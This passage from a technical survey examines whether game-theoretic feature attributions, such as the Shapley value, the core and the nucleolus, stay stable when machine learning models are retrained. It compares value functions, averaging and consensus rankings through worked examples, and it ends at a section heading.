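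Averaging may require many models to give a stable order for nearly tied features. Two features in the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, single models disagreed about the order of these two features in 45% of comparisons. Averages of 10 models disagreed just as often, and averages of 25 disagreed in 30%. The paper reports no disagreement for averages of 50, but it used only 50 models, so there was only one such average and no other to compare it with.

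The average also depends on which models go into it. Bensmail simulated researchers who average attributions over a range of penalty strengths and report the top 50 genes. The centre of the range largely determined which fitted model the list most resembled, with a rank correlation of 0.92. An average can therefore be reproducible for one choice of models and change with another. It also need not lie in the core of any of the averaged models.

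### No fixed ranking can match every model

Caraker and colleagues prove that if accurate models rank some pair of features in opposite orders, no feature ranking can at once match each model's attributions, stay the same for all the models and order every pair. A fixed ranking that orders every pair must put one of the two features first, so it contradicts a model that puts the other first. Allowing ties, or leaving some pairs unordered, removes the contradiction.

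The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, so the important question is when accurate models disagree in this way. Caraker and colleagues show that they must if two features are interchangeable in the data. If a model gives the two features different credits, swapping their roles produces an equally accurate model with the credits swapped. If training is equally likely to produce either order, two independently trained models disagree about the order half the time.

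This argument also applies to core attributions, since it requires only that swapping two features in the model swaps their credits. The nucleolus and the minimum-norm least core both have this property because their definitions do not depend on how the features are labelled. So neither can give a fixed, complete ranking that matches every model.

But real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make them so. In the breast cancer data, the mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one was clearly more important than the other, and models disagreed about their order in only 2% of comparisons.

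### From attributions back to games

The previous section's bound on the Shapley value implies that two models' Shapley values can differ greatly only if their games do too. If a feature's Shapley value for one prediction differs by d between the models, the worth of at least one coalition must differ by at least d/2.

Most of these experiments report rankings, though, and a ranking can reverse after a very small change in the attributions. The perimeter and area features had mean absolute SHAP values of 0.940 and 0.901, so even frequent reversals between them may reflect only small changes in credit. We also can't tell from a rank correlation how much any coalition's worth changed.

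Variation also depends on the attribution rule. For boosted trees on the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that 41% of pairs were unstable under TreeSHAP and 91% under permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled. Permutation importance resembles v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the most that a core attribution can give feature i. The limits of the core may therefore vary more between models than the Shapley value does, but this result cannot establish that because permutation importance is a different quantity.

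Matching Shapley values don't guarantee matching cores either. In the symmetric three-feature game, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3 whatever a pair is worth, but the core is wide when a pair is worth 0.5 and empty when it is worth 0.75. Two trained models with those games would have identical Shapley charts, but only the first would have a core attribution.

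## Does the definition of a coalition's worth decide whether retraining moves the core?

Retraining moves the core only if it changes what coalitions of features are worth, and whether it does depends heavily on the value function. Two models can make the same prediction on every row of the data and still have different interventional games, because the interventional value function also evaluates the models on inputs that never occur in the data. Their conditional games are identical, but when features duplicate each other, the core of the conditional game is usually empty.

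### Same predictions, opposite attributions

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every row of the data, with mean 0 and variance 1. Take the models

f(x) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂,

one for each number a. They all predict x₁ on every row, so no test on the data can tell them apart.

The explained-variance game of Delbianco and Tohmé holds absent features at a baseline, here 0. If only x₁ varies, the prediction is a·x₁, which has variance a². So v(1) = a², v(2) = (1 − a)² and v(12) = 1, and a core attribution can give x₁ anything from a² to 1 − (1 − a)²:

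| a | v(1) | v(2) | Core credit of x₁ | Nucleolus credit of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | exactly 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 to 0.9375 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 to 0.4375 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | exactly 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | core empty, ε* = 0.75 | 1.5 |

The models with a = 1 and a = 0 each have exactly one core attribution, and the two are opposites, so no choice of selector can make them agree. The stability bands don't show this disagreement, since they have zero width for these two models and are widest at a = 0.5.

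The data do not determine a, so it depends on the training procedure. A ridge penalty, on squared coefficients, gives a = 1/2. A LASSO penalty, on absolute coefficients, is the same for every a from 0 to 1. With gradient descent and no penalty, a depends on the starting coefficients. The two identical features get identical updates, so the difference d between their starting coefficients never changes, and training ends at a = (1 + d)/2. A new random seed therefore changes the core but not the predictions.

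### The conditional game gives every model the same answer

The conditional version of the game is Owen and Prieur's, based on the best prediction from the features in S alone:

v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] ).

Since x₁ and x₂ are equal, either one is enough to determine the prediction, so v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1 for every a. A core attribution must give each feature at least 1 out of a total of 1, so the core is empty. The least core has ε* = 1/2 and contains only (1/2, 1/2). It is now the same for every model, but it gives each feature only half of its worth alone.

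The core stays empty when other features are added to the model. If i and j duplicate each other, removing i does not reduce the coalition's worth, so a core attribution can give i at most v(N) − v(N∖{i}) = 0, but it must also give i at least v({i}). The core is therefore empty whenever the duplicates predict anything on their own, and ε* is at least v({i})/2. The duplicate-feature example in the first section has a core only because its duplicates predict nothing without feature 3. If the data contain k copies of a single useful feature, the least core gives each copy 1/k, which is (k − 1)/k less than its worth alone.

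For a single prediction, a coalition's worth can be defined as the expected prediction given its features, minus the average prediction. The same redundancy then empties the core when the prediction is above average and widens it when the prediction is below average. On a row where x₁ = x₂ = 1, all three worths are 1 and the core is empty. On a row where both are −1, all three worths are −1, and the core contains every split of −1 into two credits that are zero or negative.

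Partial correlation also affects the two games in opposite ways. Take the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, where both features are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ:

| ρ | Total variance | Interventional core credit, each feature | Conditional core credit, each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.5 | core empty, ε* = 0.1875 |
| 0 | 0.5 | exactly 0.25 | exactly 0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | core empty, ε* = 0.125 | 0.0625 to 0.1875 |

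In the interventional game, the interaction has the same sign as the correlation. The conditional game differs because, with a positive correlation, each feature carries information about the other, and the game counts that shared information twice. With a negative correlation, one feature alone gives little information about the prediction, so the conditional worths of single features are small.

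If all the features are independent, the variance of the predictions splits into non-negative parts, one for each group of features. This makes the conditional variance game convex, so its core is never empty.

### Why the conditional game barely moves

Alexey Miroshnikov and three colleagues at Discover Financial Services worked out a general theory of this in *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*. They measure the distance between two models on the data,

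d(f, g) = √ E[ (f(X) − g(X))² ],

the root-mean-square difference between their predictions. They study rules that, like the Shapley value, are fixed weighted sums of marginal contributions, and they apply each rule to every possible input, not just one.

For conditional games, they prove that the attributions are continuous in d. With the Shapley value, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' attributions, taken over all features together, is at most d(f, g). This bound holds however strongly the features depend on each other and whatever formula the models use, because E[f | X_S] and E[g | X_S] each average one model's predictions, and averaging can't increase the mean-square difference between the models.

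The same reasoning applies to the least core, although the theorem does not cover it because the least core is not a weighted sum of marginal contributions. In the conditional variance game, the square root of v(S) changes by at most d for every coalition S. As d shrinks to zero, all the worths converge, and the least core also converges by the Hoffman bound from the section on small changes. The nucleolus and the minimum-norm least core converge as well. If d is zero, the two games are identical, and so is everything computed from them. When d is small but positive, the core itself has no similar guarantee of stability.

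The definition can matter a lot when features are nearly identical. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.98, and one model outputs x₁ while another outputs x₂. Their predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and differ by only 0.2 in root mean square. The interventional variance game gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. The conditional game gives least-core attributions of (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52).

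Closeness in d is a stronger condition than similar accuracy. Miroshnikov and colleagues define their Rashomon set by the distance between predictions, whereas the usual definition uses the loss. For squared error, however, a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, E[Y | X], by its squared distance from that predictor, so two models that are each within τ of the lowest possible loss are within 2√τ of each other. If τ is 1% of the outcome's variance, that bound is 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome.

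Classification accuracy gives no such bound. Two classifiers can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different rows, and then even their conditional games can be far apart.

### When the interventional game can jump

For the interventional case, Miroshnikov and colleagues study the marginal game, which averages over the absent features' values in the data instead of fixing them at a baseline. The worth of a coalition in this game depends on the model's predictions for mixed inputs. Each mixed input takes the features in a randomly chosen coalition from one row and the remaining features from another, unrelated row. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that marginal attributions are continuous in the distance between models measured over these mixed inputs.

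That distance can be large even when d is zero. In the two-feature example, the random coalition is empty or contains both features half the time. The mixed input then effectively comes from a single row, where the models x₁ and x₂ agree. In the other half, the features x₁ and x₂ are independent, so the models' difference, x₁ − x₂, has variance 2. The distance between the models over mixed inputs is therefore 1, although it is 0 on the data.

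Whether d still controls the attributions depends on how the probabilities of mixed inputs compare with those of real ones:

- If some set of mixed inputs has positive probability but zero probability in the data, two models can agree on all the data and have different marginal games. Exact duplicates are in this situation.
- If no set of mixed inputs is more than M times as likely as it is in the data, for some fixed M, the attributions are continuous in d. The bound gets weaker as the features become more dependent. For one feature's Shapley value, it is (1 + 2m)·d, where m is the most that the likelihood ratio, mixed to real, differs from 1.
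- If the ratio grows without limit fast enough for some pair of features, the attributions can change by any multiple of d.

The last condition is easy to meet, since any two normal features with non-zero correlation satisfy it. As one feature becomes more extreme, values near zero for the other become extremely rare in the data, but mixing produces that combination far more often.

The models behind this result can be strange, though, such as one that is zero except where data almost never occur. Miroshnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the space of all such models is much larger than any class that training produces. For linear models with two features of variance 1 and correlation ρ, the Shapley attributions can change by at most d/√(1 − |ρ|). When ρ is 0.98, this limit is about 7d, and replacing the model x₁ with the model x₂ changes the attributions by that much.

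They also give an example in which the attributions become very large as the predictions approach zero. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each consist of the same signal, with variance 1, plus separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The function 10(x₁ − x₂) then has a standard deviation of only 0.14 on the data, but its marginal attributions, 10x₁ and −10x₂, have standard deviations of about 10. Adding this function to a model would barely change its predictions.

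When retraining adds or removes a sum of single-feature terms, as in that example, each coalition's worth changes by the sum of its members' terms. The whole core therefore shifts by those terms and keeps its shape.

For instance, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data behind the three-feature example, and retraining adds 30(x₁ − x₂) to the model, which changes none of its predictions on the data. With the same baseline of 0, the nucleolus moves from (50, 30, 20) to (80, 0, 20), and the core range of feature 1 moves from 0–80 to 30–110. ε* stays at −20, so a comfortable margin against an empty core does not show whether the core will stay in the same place.

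### Refitting the model on each subset

A third way to define v(S) is to train a new model on only the features in S and measure its performance, as Yan and Procaccia do with test accuracy. No model has to process an input with missing features, so this definition requires no baseline or conditional distribution.

This game is close to the conditional one. With squared error, unlimited data and a flexible enough class of models, the best predictor from S is E[Y | X_S]. The variance of this predictor is the conditional worth of S for the best predictor from all the features. Miroshnikov and colleagues similarly prove that the conditional attributions of the outcome Y equal those of E[Y | X].

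Redundant features therefore empty the core here too. If a model trained on x₁ alone does as well as one trained on x₂ alone or on both, all three worths are equal, and ε* is half of that common value. Using raw accuracy as the worth can also empty the core, even without redundancy. With two equally common classes, guessing is right half the time, so even a useless feature has a worth of 0.5. Three features must then receive at least 1.5 in total, but accuracy can't exceed 1. Subtracting the accuracy of guessing from each worth fixes this, but redundant features still empty the core.

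Retraining hardly changes the refitted game if accuracy is reproducible. If every subset's model is retrained and no accuracy changes by more than τ, then no worth changes by more than τ and ε* changes by at most 2τ, even if the new models rely on completely different features. But the refitted game therefore can't explain how a particular model uses the features. It describes only what the features make possible, so it is the same for the models x₁ and x₂.

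### Treating duplicates as one feature

Miroshnikov and colleagues propose grouping dependent features and treating each group as a single player. If the groups are independent, mixing whole groups from different rows produces only combinations that the data could contain. The marginal and conditional games played by the groups are then identical, so they have the same core. In the two-feature example, the single group {x₁, x₂} receives the full credit of 1 under every model, and no coalition receives less than its worth.

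The groups come from clustering features by the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that is 0 only for independent features. If the groups are only nearly independent, the two sets of Shapley attributions differ by a bounded amount. The result also requires absent groups to take their values from the data. A fixed baseline may still put a group's features in a combination that never occurs.

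One intended use is lending. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons, and a customer who applies twice may be assessed by different versions of a model. Explanations by group would stay similar if the versions made similar predictions, but they don't show which feature in a group mattered. Some rules, such as the Owen value, divide a group's credit among its features. The group totals remain stable, but the individual credits can still jump when features within a group depend on each other.

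### Does the value function matter more than the attribution rule?

Il Idrissi and colleagues call the value function the most significant decision in feature attribution, and the attribution rule a less crucial one. An example from Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, supports them. A model recommends that a moving company hire an applicant only if he is male and good at lifting. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The table explains the recommendation for a man who lifts well, using four value functions from existing methods. The Shapley values are Merrick and Taly's, and the core ranges follow from the same worths:

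| Source of the absent features' values | Total credit | Shapley: male, lifting | Core: male | Core: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows that match the present features | 0.50 | 0.028, 0.472 | empty | empty |
| Any row | 0.50 | 0.050, 0.450 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Each feature from a separate row | 0.55 | 0.075, 0.475 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| All values equally likely | 0.75 | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |

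The credit for being male is at most 0.10 in two of the cores and at least 0.25 in another, so any attribution from the first two differs from any in the third by at least 0.15 on this feature.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise blame the value function, not the Shapley value, for misleading scores. One of their models, with its free constant set to 1, takes two yes-or-no features and outputs −5 for (0, 0), 3 for (0, 1), and 1 for both (1, 0) and (1, 1). At the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the expected-value game assigns a worth of 1 to feature 1, 2 to feature 2, and 1 to the two together. The Shapley value is then (0, 1), which gives feature 1 no credit. Switching to the least core does not help, because its only attribution is also (0, 1).

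They instead propose a value function based on logic. A simple function of this kind gives a coalition 1 if fixing its features guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. It produces the sensible core attribution (1, 0) here, but it would not make attributions stable under retraining. If one classifier copies x₁ and another copies x₂, their only core attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, even if the two features are always equal in the data.

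Another example from Il Idrissi and colleagues shows that the attribution rule can still matter a great deal. The model is x₁ + x₂, and a third feature, which the model ignores, has correlation ρ with x₁. In the conditional variance game, the Shapley value and the only least-core attribution both give the ignored feature a share of ρ²/4. For the same value function, a rule called proportional marginal effects gives it zero.

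That rule uses the loss from removing a group, v(N) − v(N∖S), instead of the group's own worth. Using these losses in the core conditions reverses them, so no group may receive more than it achieves alone. In this example, the ignored feature can then receive any share from 0 to ρ²/2. In the two-feature example, x₁ and x₂ can split the credit in any way that gives neither a negative share. The resulting set is nonempty and the same for all the models, but it is far too wide to show which duplicate matters.

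For stability under retraining, the value function matters more than the rule that picks a point from the core. When duplicate features give two models different one-point cores, no such rule can make their attributions agree, but a conditional value function makes them agree under every rule.

### Objections to conditional games

The main objection to conditional games is that they credit features the model does not use. Merrick and Taly show this with a second hiring model, which recommends every man and ignores lifting. In their data, every applicant who lifts well is male, so good lifting implies a recommendation. For a man who lifts well, each feature alone is worth 0.1, and so are the two together. The Shapley value and the least core both give each feature 0.05. Someone checking the model for sex discrimination would wrongly conclude that lifting matters as much as sex. The interventional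 game has a single core attribution, which gives 0.1 to sex and nothing to lifting.

Miroshnikov and colleagues reply that this is a property of the conditional game, not a flaw, because the game describes how the features relate to the predictions in the data. They suggest that the conditional game may be preferable for understanding what lies behind the data, and recommend the marginal game for explaining the model.

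The instability of the interventional core can be useful for the second aim. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings of the same temperature from two sensors. A model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ make the same predictions until the second sensor breaks, after which only the first model still works. The interventional attributions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), show this difference before the sensor breaks, whereas the conditional attribution is (1/2, 1/2) for both models.

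Conditional games can also make an important signal look minor. If nine features are copies of a signal with variance 1, and the model adds an independent feature with variance 0.2, the conditional least core ranks the independent feature first, giving it 0.2 and each copy 0.11.

Conditional worths are hard to estimate in practice. Each one requires the expected prediction given a particular combination of feature values, and with many features, few rows match any given combination. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider the exact calculation typically infeasible in that case, and they know of no rigorous error bounds for the existing approximations.

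Some common tools lack the stability expected in theory. KernelSHAP assumes the features are independent, so in effect it estimates the marginal game. One version of TreeSHAP approximates conditioning by following the branches of the model's trees. Its results depend on how the trees are built, so two sets of trees with nearly the same predictions can get different attributions.

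## Can one attribution lie in the core of every retrained model?

One attribution can sometimes lie in the core of every retrained model. If the models have the same total v(N), this happens when v(N) can be divided among the features so that every coalition gets at least its highest worth in any model. If no such division exists, we can still average over the models, but the average may lie in none of their cores.

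### The core of the highest worths

Take K models whose games v₁, …, v_K have the same total. An attribution x lies in all K cores if x(S) is at least v_k(S) for every model k and every proper coalition S, so x(S) must be at least the highest of S's K worths. The common attributions therefore form the core of a single game, which keeps the total v(N) and gives each proper coalition the worth

v_max(S) = max { v₁(S), …, v_K(S) }.

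Raja and Grammatico (2020) call this set the robust core in *Payoff distribution in robust coalitional games on time-varying networks*. In their motivating example, households share the savings from running their batteries together, and the savings of smaller groups are uncertain. If one game in the family has the highest worth for every coalition, they equate the robust core with the core of that game. Retrained models will seldom produce such a game, but the argument above does not need one.

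The collinear models a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ from the previous section all have a total variance of 1, so we can compare their cores directly:

| Models | Highest worths of {1} and {2} | Credit of x₁ in both cores | ε* of v_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.64 | −0.14 |
| a = 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.64, 0.16 | 0.64 to 0.84 | −0.10 |
| a = 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.64, 0.64 | none | 0.14 |
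| a = 1 and 0 | 1, 1 | none | 0.50 |

The last column gives the smallest worst-case excess that one attribution can achieve over all coalitions and both models. For a = 1 and a = 0, the attribution (1/2, 1/2) achieves this minimum. It leaves x₁ short by 1/2 in one model and x₂ short by 1/2 in the other, and any other split makes one of those shortfalls larger.

With more features, comparing models two at a time is not enough. Consider three models, again at the input (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0:

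80x₁x₂ + 20x₁x₂x₃, 80x₁x₃ + 20x₁x₂x₃ and 80x₂x₃ + 20x₁x₂x₃.

Each model makes one pair worth 80 out of 100, which caps the third feature at 20. Any two of the models have core attributions in common. For example, (60, 20, 20) is in the cores of the first two. But the three models together cap every feature at 20, so the credits can't add up to the required 100 and no attribution is in all three cores. In v_max each pair is worth 80, so the equal split is the best available, and it leaves each pair 13.3 short in the model that makes that pair worth 80. By Helly's theorem on convex sets, with n features it is enough to check groups of n models, because if every n of the cores have a point in common, all of them do.

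If a single model's game has a negative ε*, its least-core attributions stay in the core of any retrained model with the same total, as long as no coalition's worth rises by more than |ε*|. *Robust Stable Payoff Distribution in Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Doan and Nguyen, 2014) calls |ε*| the stability value of the game. For the model with a = 0.5 it is 0.25, and the attribution (1/2, 1/2) is in the core of every model with a between 0.29 and 0.71. If the total stays the same and every other coalition's worth rises by |ε*|, only least-core attributions remain in the core. This is a practical reason to allow ε* to be negative when choosing an attribution.

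### When the totals differ

Two models that make different predictions usually have different totals, in which case no single attribution can be efficient for both. Doan and Nguyen solve this by fixing each player's share of the total instead of an amount. A vector of shares y that adds up to 1 is in their robust core if y(S) is at least v(S)/v(N) for every coalition S in every game v. They prove that the robust core is the core of the game that gives each coalition its highest share in any of the games. Delbianco and Tohmé already divide every worth by v(N) in the explained-variance game, so their attributions can be compared across models in this way.

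Shares require a positive total, so they can't be used for many explanations of single predictions, where the prediction can be below the baseline. Fixed shares can also fall outside the core when a feature's separate contribution changes. In an example from Doan and Nguyen, three players are worth 1 each alone, the pairs are worth 2, 2 and 3, and all three together are worth 5. Each player's contribution can then rise or fall by up to Δ, by the same amount in every coalition. Such a change moves the core without altering its shape, so every game in the family has the same margin, ε* = −0.5. But when Δ exceeds 5/13 (about 0.38), no fixed shares are in the core of every game, because the highest minimum share for player 1 and the highest minimum combined share for players 2 and 3 across the games add up to more than 1.

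*Robust Newsvendor Games with Ambiguity in Demand Distributions* (Doan and Nguyen, 2014) describes a more flexible scheme from Jeroen Suijs and colleagues. Player i receives a fixed amount dᵢ plus a fraction rᵢ of the difference between the actual total and the expected total. For example, the additive models 50x₁ + 50x₂ and 50x₁ + 60x₂ have (50, 50) and (50, 60) as their only core attributions, and no fixed shares can match both. With the average total of 105 as the expected total, the amounts d = (50, 55) and fractions r = (0, 1) give both attributions exactly.

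With only two models, though, this scheme can reproduce any two core attributions in which no feature loses credit as the total rises, so it becomes a real test only with three or more. It also replaces the single attribution with a rule that has two numbers per feature.

### Will the attribution survive the next model?

An attribution in the core of K retrained models may not be in the core of the next one. *Probabilistically robust stabilizing allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (Pantazis, Fabiani and colleagues, 2022) bounds the probability of this, assuming that the K games are independent draws from one unknown distribution and that v(N) is fixed. The paper calls the set of attributions common to all K cores the scenario core.

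The bound depends on how many of the games matter. Let s be the smallest number of sampled games that produce the same common core as all K. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that the next game excludes any part of the common core is at most ε, where, in the simplest version,

C(K, s) (1 − ε)^(K − s) = β / K,

and C(K, s) is the number of ways to choose s games out of K. If four models determine the common core, the formula gives these limits at 99% confidence:

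| Models trained, K | Highest chance that the next model excludes part of the common core |
|---|---|
| 20 | 63% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 500 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% |

Pantazis and colleagues tested their bound on a four-player game in which the worth of every proper coalition varied randomly by up to 0.5. They drew between 200 and 2,000 games, then checked the common core against a million new games. The failure rate was always below the bound. No more than four of the sampled games ever determined the common core, because only the four coalitions of three players impose binding constraints in this example. For each of these coalitions, the probability that its worth in the next game exceeds its worth in all K sampled games is 1/(K + 1), so the average failure rate with 200 games is about 2%. The formula above gives a limit of 15% at the 99.99% confidence they used.

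In other games s can be much larger, because each coalition might reach its highest worth in a different model. Ten features have 1,022 proper coalitions, so 100 models might all matter, and the bound would then be useless. *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (Pantazis, Fele and colleagues, 2023) gives better bounds by protecting one chosen attribution instead of the whole set. These bounds depend on the number of players, not the number of coalitions. The paper's setting is more complicated than retraining, since each player draws its own private sample of games.

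When all the models form one pool, a short argument gives a similar result. Choose the minimum-norm attribution in the least core of v_max. This choice determines n numbers: n − 1 free credits and ε*. In an optimisation of this kind with n unknowns, at most n of the games can be decisive, meaning that leaving one out would change the answer. Now train one more model and suppose that it under-credits some coalition by more than the old ε*. Then it must be decisive among the K + 1 models. If all the models come from the same random procedure, the new one is no more likely than any other to be decisive, so the probability is at most

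n / (K + 1).

If the old ε* is zero or negative, this also limits the chance that the attribution is outside the new model's core. With 15 features, that chance is at most 15% for 100 models and at most 1% for about 1,500. The calculation requires the worth of every coalition in every model.

If the common core is empty, Pantazis, Fabiani and colleagues look for an attribution that minimises the sum, over the sampled games, of the largest shortfall in each. They call the result a least-core attribution, but minimising the sum can give a different answer from minimising the worst case. If seven of ten retrained models have a = 1 and three have a = 0, the sum is smallest at (1, 0), which is in the core of seven models and leaves x₂ short by 1 in the other three. The least core of v_max contains only (1/2, 1/2), which is in none of the ten cores but is never short by more than 1/2. In a version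 of the four-player test with an empty common core, drawing more games barely reduced the failure rate, because larger samples added more constraints that the attribution could not meet.

The sampling assumption holds for retrained models if each one is trained separately on the same data, with seeds and any hyperparameters drawn in the same way. The guarantee then covers the next model from that procedure. It does not cover a different penalty strength or model class, or an accurate model that the procedure never produces. Choosing models after seeing how they use the features, as the DASH method does, breaks the assumption. A fixed accuracy threshold does not break it, provided the next model must pass the threshold too. Both papers require a fixed total, so if the models' totals differ, the attributions must be expressed as shares of each model's total, and the guarantee then applies to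 those shares. *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (2023) gives a guarantee that also covers distributions close to the sampled one.

### Averaging over models

Even when the models' cores have no attribution in common, averaging one core attribution from each model gives an attribution in the core of the mean game, whose worths are the averages of the models' worths. Let x_k be a core attribution of model k. For every coalition S, the total credit x_k(S) is at least the worth v_k(S), so the average credit across models is at least the average worth. The mean attribution also adds up to the mean total, so the models' totals need not be equal.

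For the models with a = 1 and a = 0, the mean game gives each feature a worth of 1/2 and both together a worth of 1. Its only core attribution is (1/2, 1/2), which under-credits one feature in each original model. An attribution in the core of the mean game can therefore lie outside the core of every model in the average.

The mean of the models' Shapley values is the Shapley value of the mean game, because the Shapley value is linear. The nucleolus and the minimum-norm least core are not linear, and the three-feature example shows the effect when two retrained models give v(12) as 55 and 65:

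| Rule | v(12) = 55 | v(12) = 65 | Mean of the two | Mean game, v(12) = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (42.5, 32.5, 25) | (44.2, 34.2, 21.7) | (43.3, 33.3, 23.3) | (43.3, 33.3, 23.3) |
| Nucleolus | (47.5, 30, 22.5) | (51.25, 31.25, 17.5) | (49.4, 30.6, 20) | (50, 30, 20) |
| Minimum-norm | (40, 37.5, 22.5) | (41.25, 41.25, 17.5) | (40.6, 39.4, 20) | (40, 40, 20) |

The differences are small here, but they do not vanish as the number of models grows. The average of the models' nucleoli and the nucleolus of their mean game both converge, but generally to different attributions. Anyone who reports an averaged nucleolus should therefore state which of the two it is. The nucleolus of the mean game seems preferable, because it is always in that game's least core and still works when some of the models have empty cores.

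Averaging Shapley values can produce a poor feature ranking, even though Shapley values are linear. Li and colleagues score a ranking by the total worth of its successive feature sets. They found two four-player games whose Shapley rankings each get the highest possible score, while the Shapley ranking of the games' sum gets the lowest possible score for that sum. They found the example by random search, so we can't tell how often fitted models behave like this.

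### The average model and the average game

Researchers often average the models' predictions and explain the ensemble. This gives the mean game only if the value function is linear in the model. It is linear for a single prediction when v(S) is the model's output with only the features in S present, minus its output at the baseline. The ensemble's output on every input is the average of the models' outputs, so each coalition's worth is also the average of its worths across the models.

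SHAP values are linear in the model, so DASH's averaged SHAP values equal the SHAP values of the average of its models, provided the background data are the same for all of them. The advantage that Caraker and colleagues found for DASH over a single boosted model with as many trees must therefore come from how DASH trains and selects its models, not from averaging their explanations.

The explained-variance game is not linear. The average of the models x₁ and x₂ is (x₁ + x₂)/2, the model with a = 0.5:

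| Game | Worth of each feature alone | Total | Core credit of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the games for a = 1 and a = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | exactly 0.5 |
| Game of the average model, a = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The ensemble's worths are no higher than those of the mean game, because the variance of an average is at most the average of the variances. If all the models make the same predictions on the data, the two games have the same total, so the core of the ensemble contains the core of the mean game. An average of the models' core attributions is then a core attribution of the ensemble. When the predictions differ, the ensemble's total is also lower, and this argument no longer applies.

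### Rankings that every good model shares

Even when models have no core attribution in common, one feature can matter more than another in all of them. Laberge and colleagues report only the comparisons that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. They also rank two features only if each one's credit has the same sign in all the models.

A small experiment by Laberge and colleagues shows how this differs from averaging. They trained five neural networks on simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ have symmetrical roles. At the input they explained, four networks gave x₂ more credit than x₁, and the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, gave x₁ more. Averaging the networks, or averaging their rankings, puts x₂ first. The consensus ranking does not order x₁ and x₂ but places both above x₃. Laberge and colleagues also prove that a consensus comparison always agrees with both kinds of average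 if the attribution is linear in the model and the averaged models are in the Rashomon set.

Linearity also makes it possible to check the whole Rashomon set instead of a sample. For linear regression with squared loss, the coefficients of all sufficiently accurate models form an ellipsoid. The difference between two features' credits is a linear function of the coefficients, so a formula gives its smallest and largest values over the ellipsoid. The same method works for additive models, in which each feature contributes through its own curve.

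An additive model's game for a single prediction has no interactions, so the SHAP attribution is the only one in the core, and a consensus on SHAP values is also a consensus on core attributions. Laberge and colleagues applied the method to house prices with 15 features, after removing features that were strongly correlated with others. For one expensive house, all the accurate models ranked overall quality first but differed in how they ranked garage area and the areas of the two floors. For the cheapest house, the best-fitting model gave the missing garage clearly negative credit, but the sign varied among the accurate models, so the consensus omits it. Predictions for that house ranged from $40,000 to $83,000, so the models' totals differed and no attribution could be in all their cores, but part of the ranking was still the same in every model.

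The consensus depends on how much extra error the Rashomon set tolerates. A higher tolerance admits more models, and any one of them can remove a comparison by contradicting it. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of comparisons that remain against the tolerance and choose a value at a bend in the curve, so that raising it slightly would remove few of the comparisons they report.

DASH, which came later, instead gives a complete ranking and an index of how stable each feature's importance is. Laberge and colleagues had already objected to such feature-by-feature measures. In their simulation, x₁ and x₂ had the most variable credits, but both ranked above x₃ in every network. Unlike an index for each feature, the consensus shows which comparisons are safe, though it leaves nearly tied features unordered.

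When cores have many points, we can compare feature rankings across models in two ways. The strict version requires feature i to outrank feature j in every core attribution of every model. We can test this by running the linear program for rankings on each model separately. At the speed Delbianco and Tohmé reported for their 15-feature retail model, testing every pair in 100 such models would take a little over an hour, once all the worths are known. The weaker version considers only attributions that lie in all the cores. For a = 0.8 and a = 0.6, x₁ receives at least 0.64 in every common attribution, so it ranks first in all of them. x₁ doesn't rank first under the strict version, because the model with a = 0.6 also has core attributions that give it as little as 0.36.

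If a comparison passes the strict test, it also holds for any average of core attributions, one from each model. It may not hold throughout the core of the mean game, which can contain attributions that are not such averages. In the symmetric three-feature game, core attributions give each feature at least 0.2 when pairs are worth 0.6, and at least 0 when pairs are worth 0. An average of one attribution from each core therefore gives each feature at least 0.1. But the core of the mean game, where pairs are worth 0.3, also contains attributions that give a feature nothing.

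It is easier to guarantee that the next model will rank two features in the same order than that an attribution will lie in its core. Suppose we rank two features by the same rule in each of K + 1 independently trained models. The first K models can all give one order and the last model the other only if exactly one model differs from the rest and it is the last. The probability of that is at most 1/(K + 1), however many features there are. With K = 100, this is just under 1% for any one pair. But 15 features make 105 pairs, so the upper bound on the expected number of such reversals is about one.

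## What have tests with resampled data, repeated training and sampled coalitions found?

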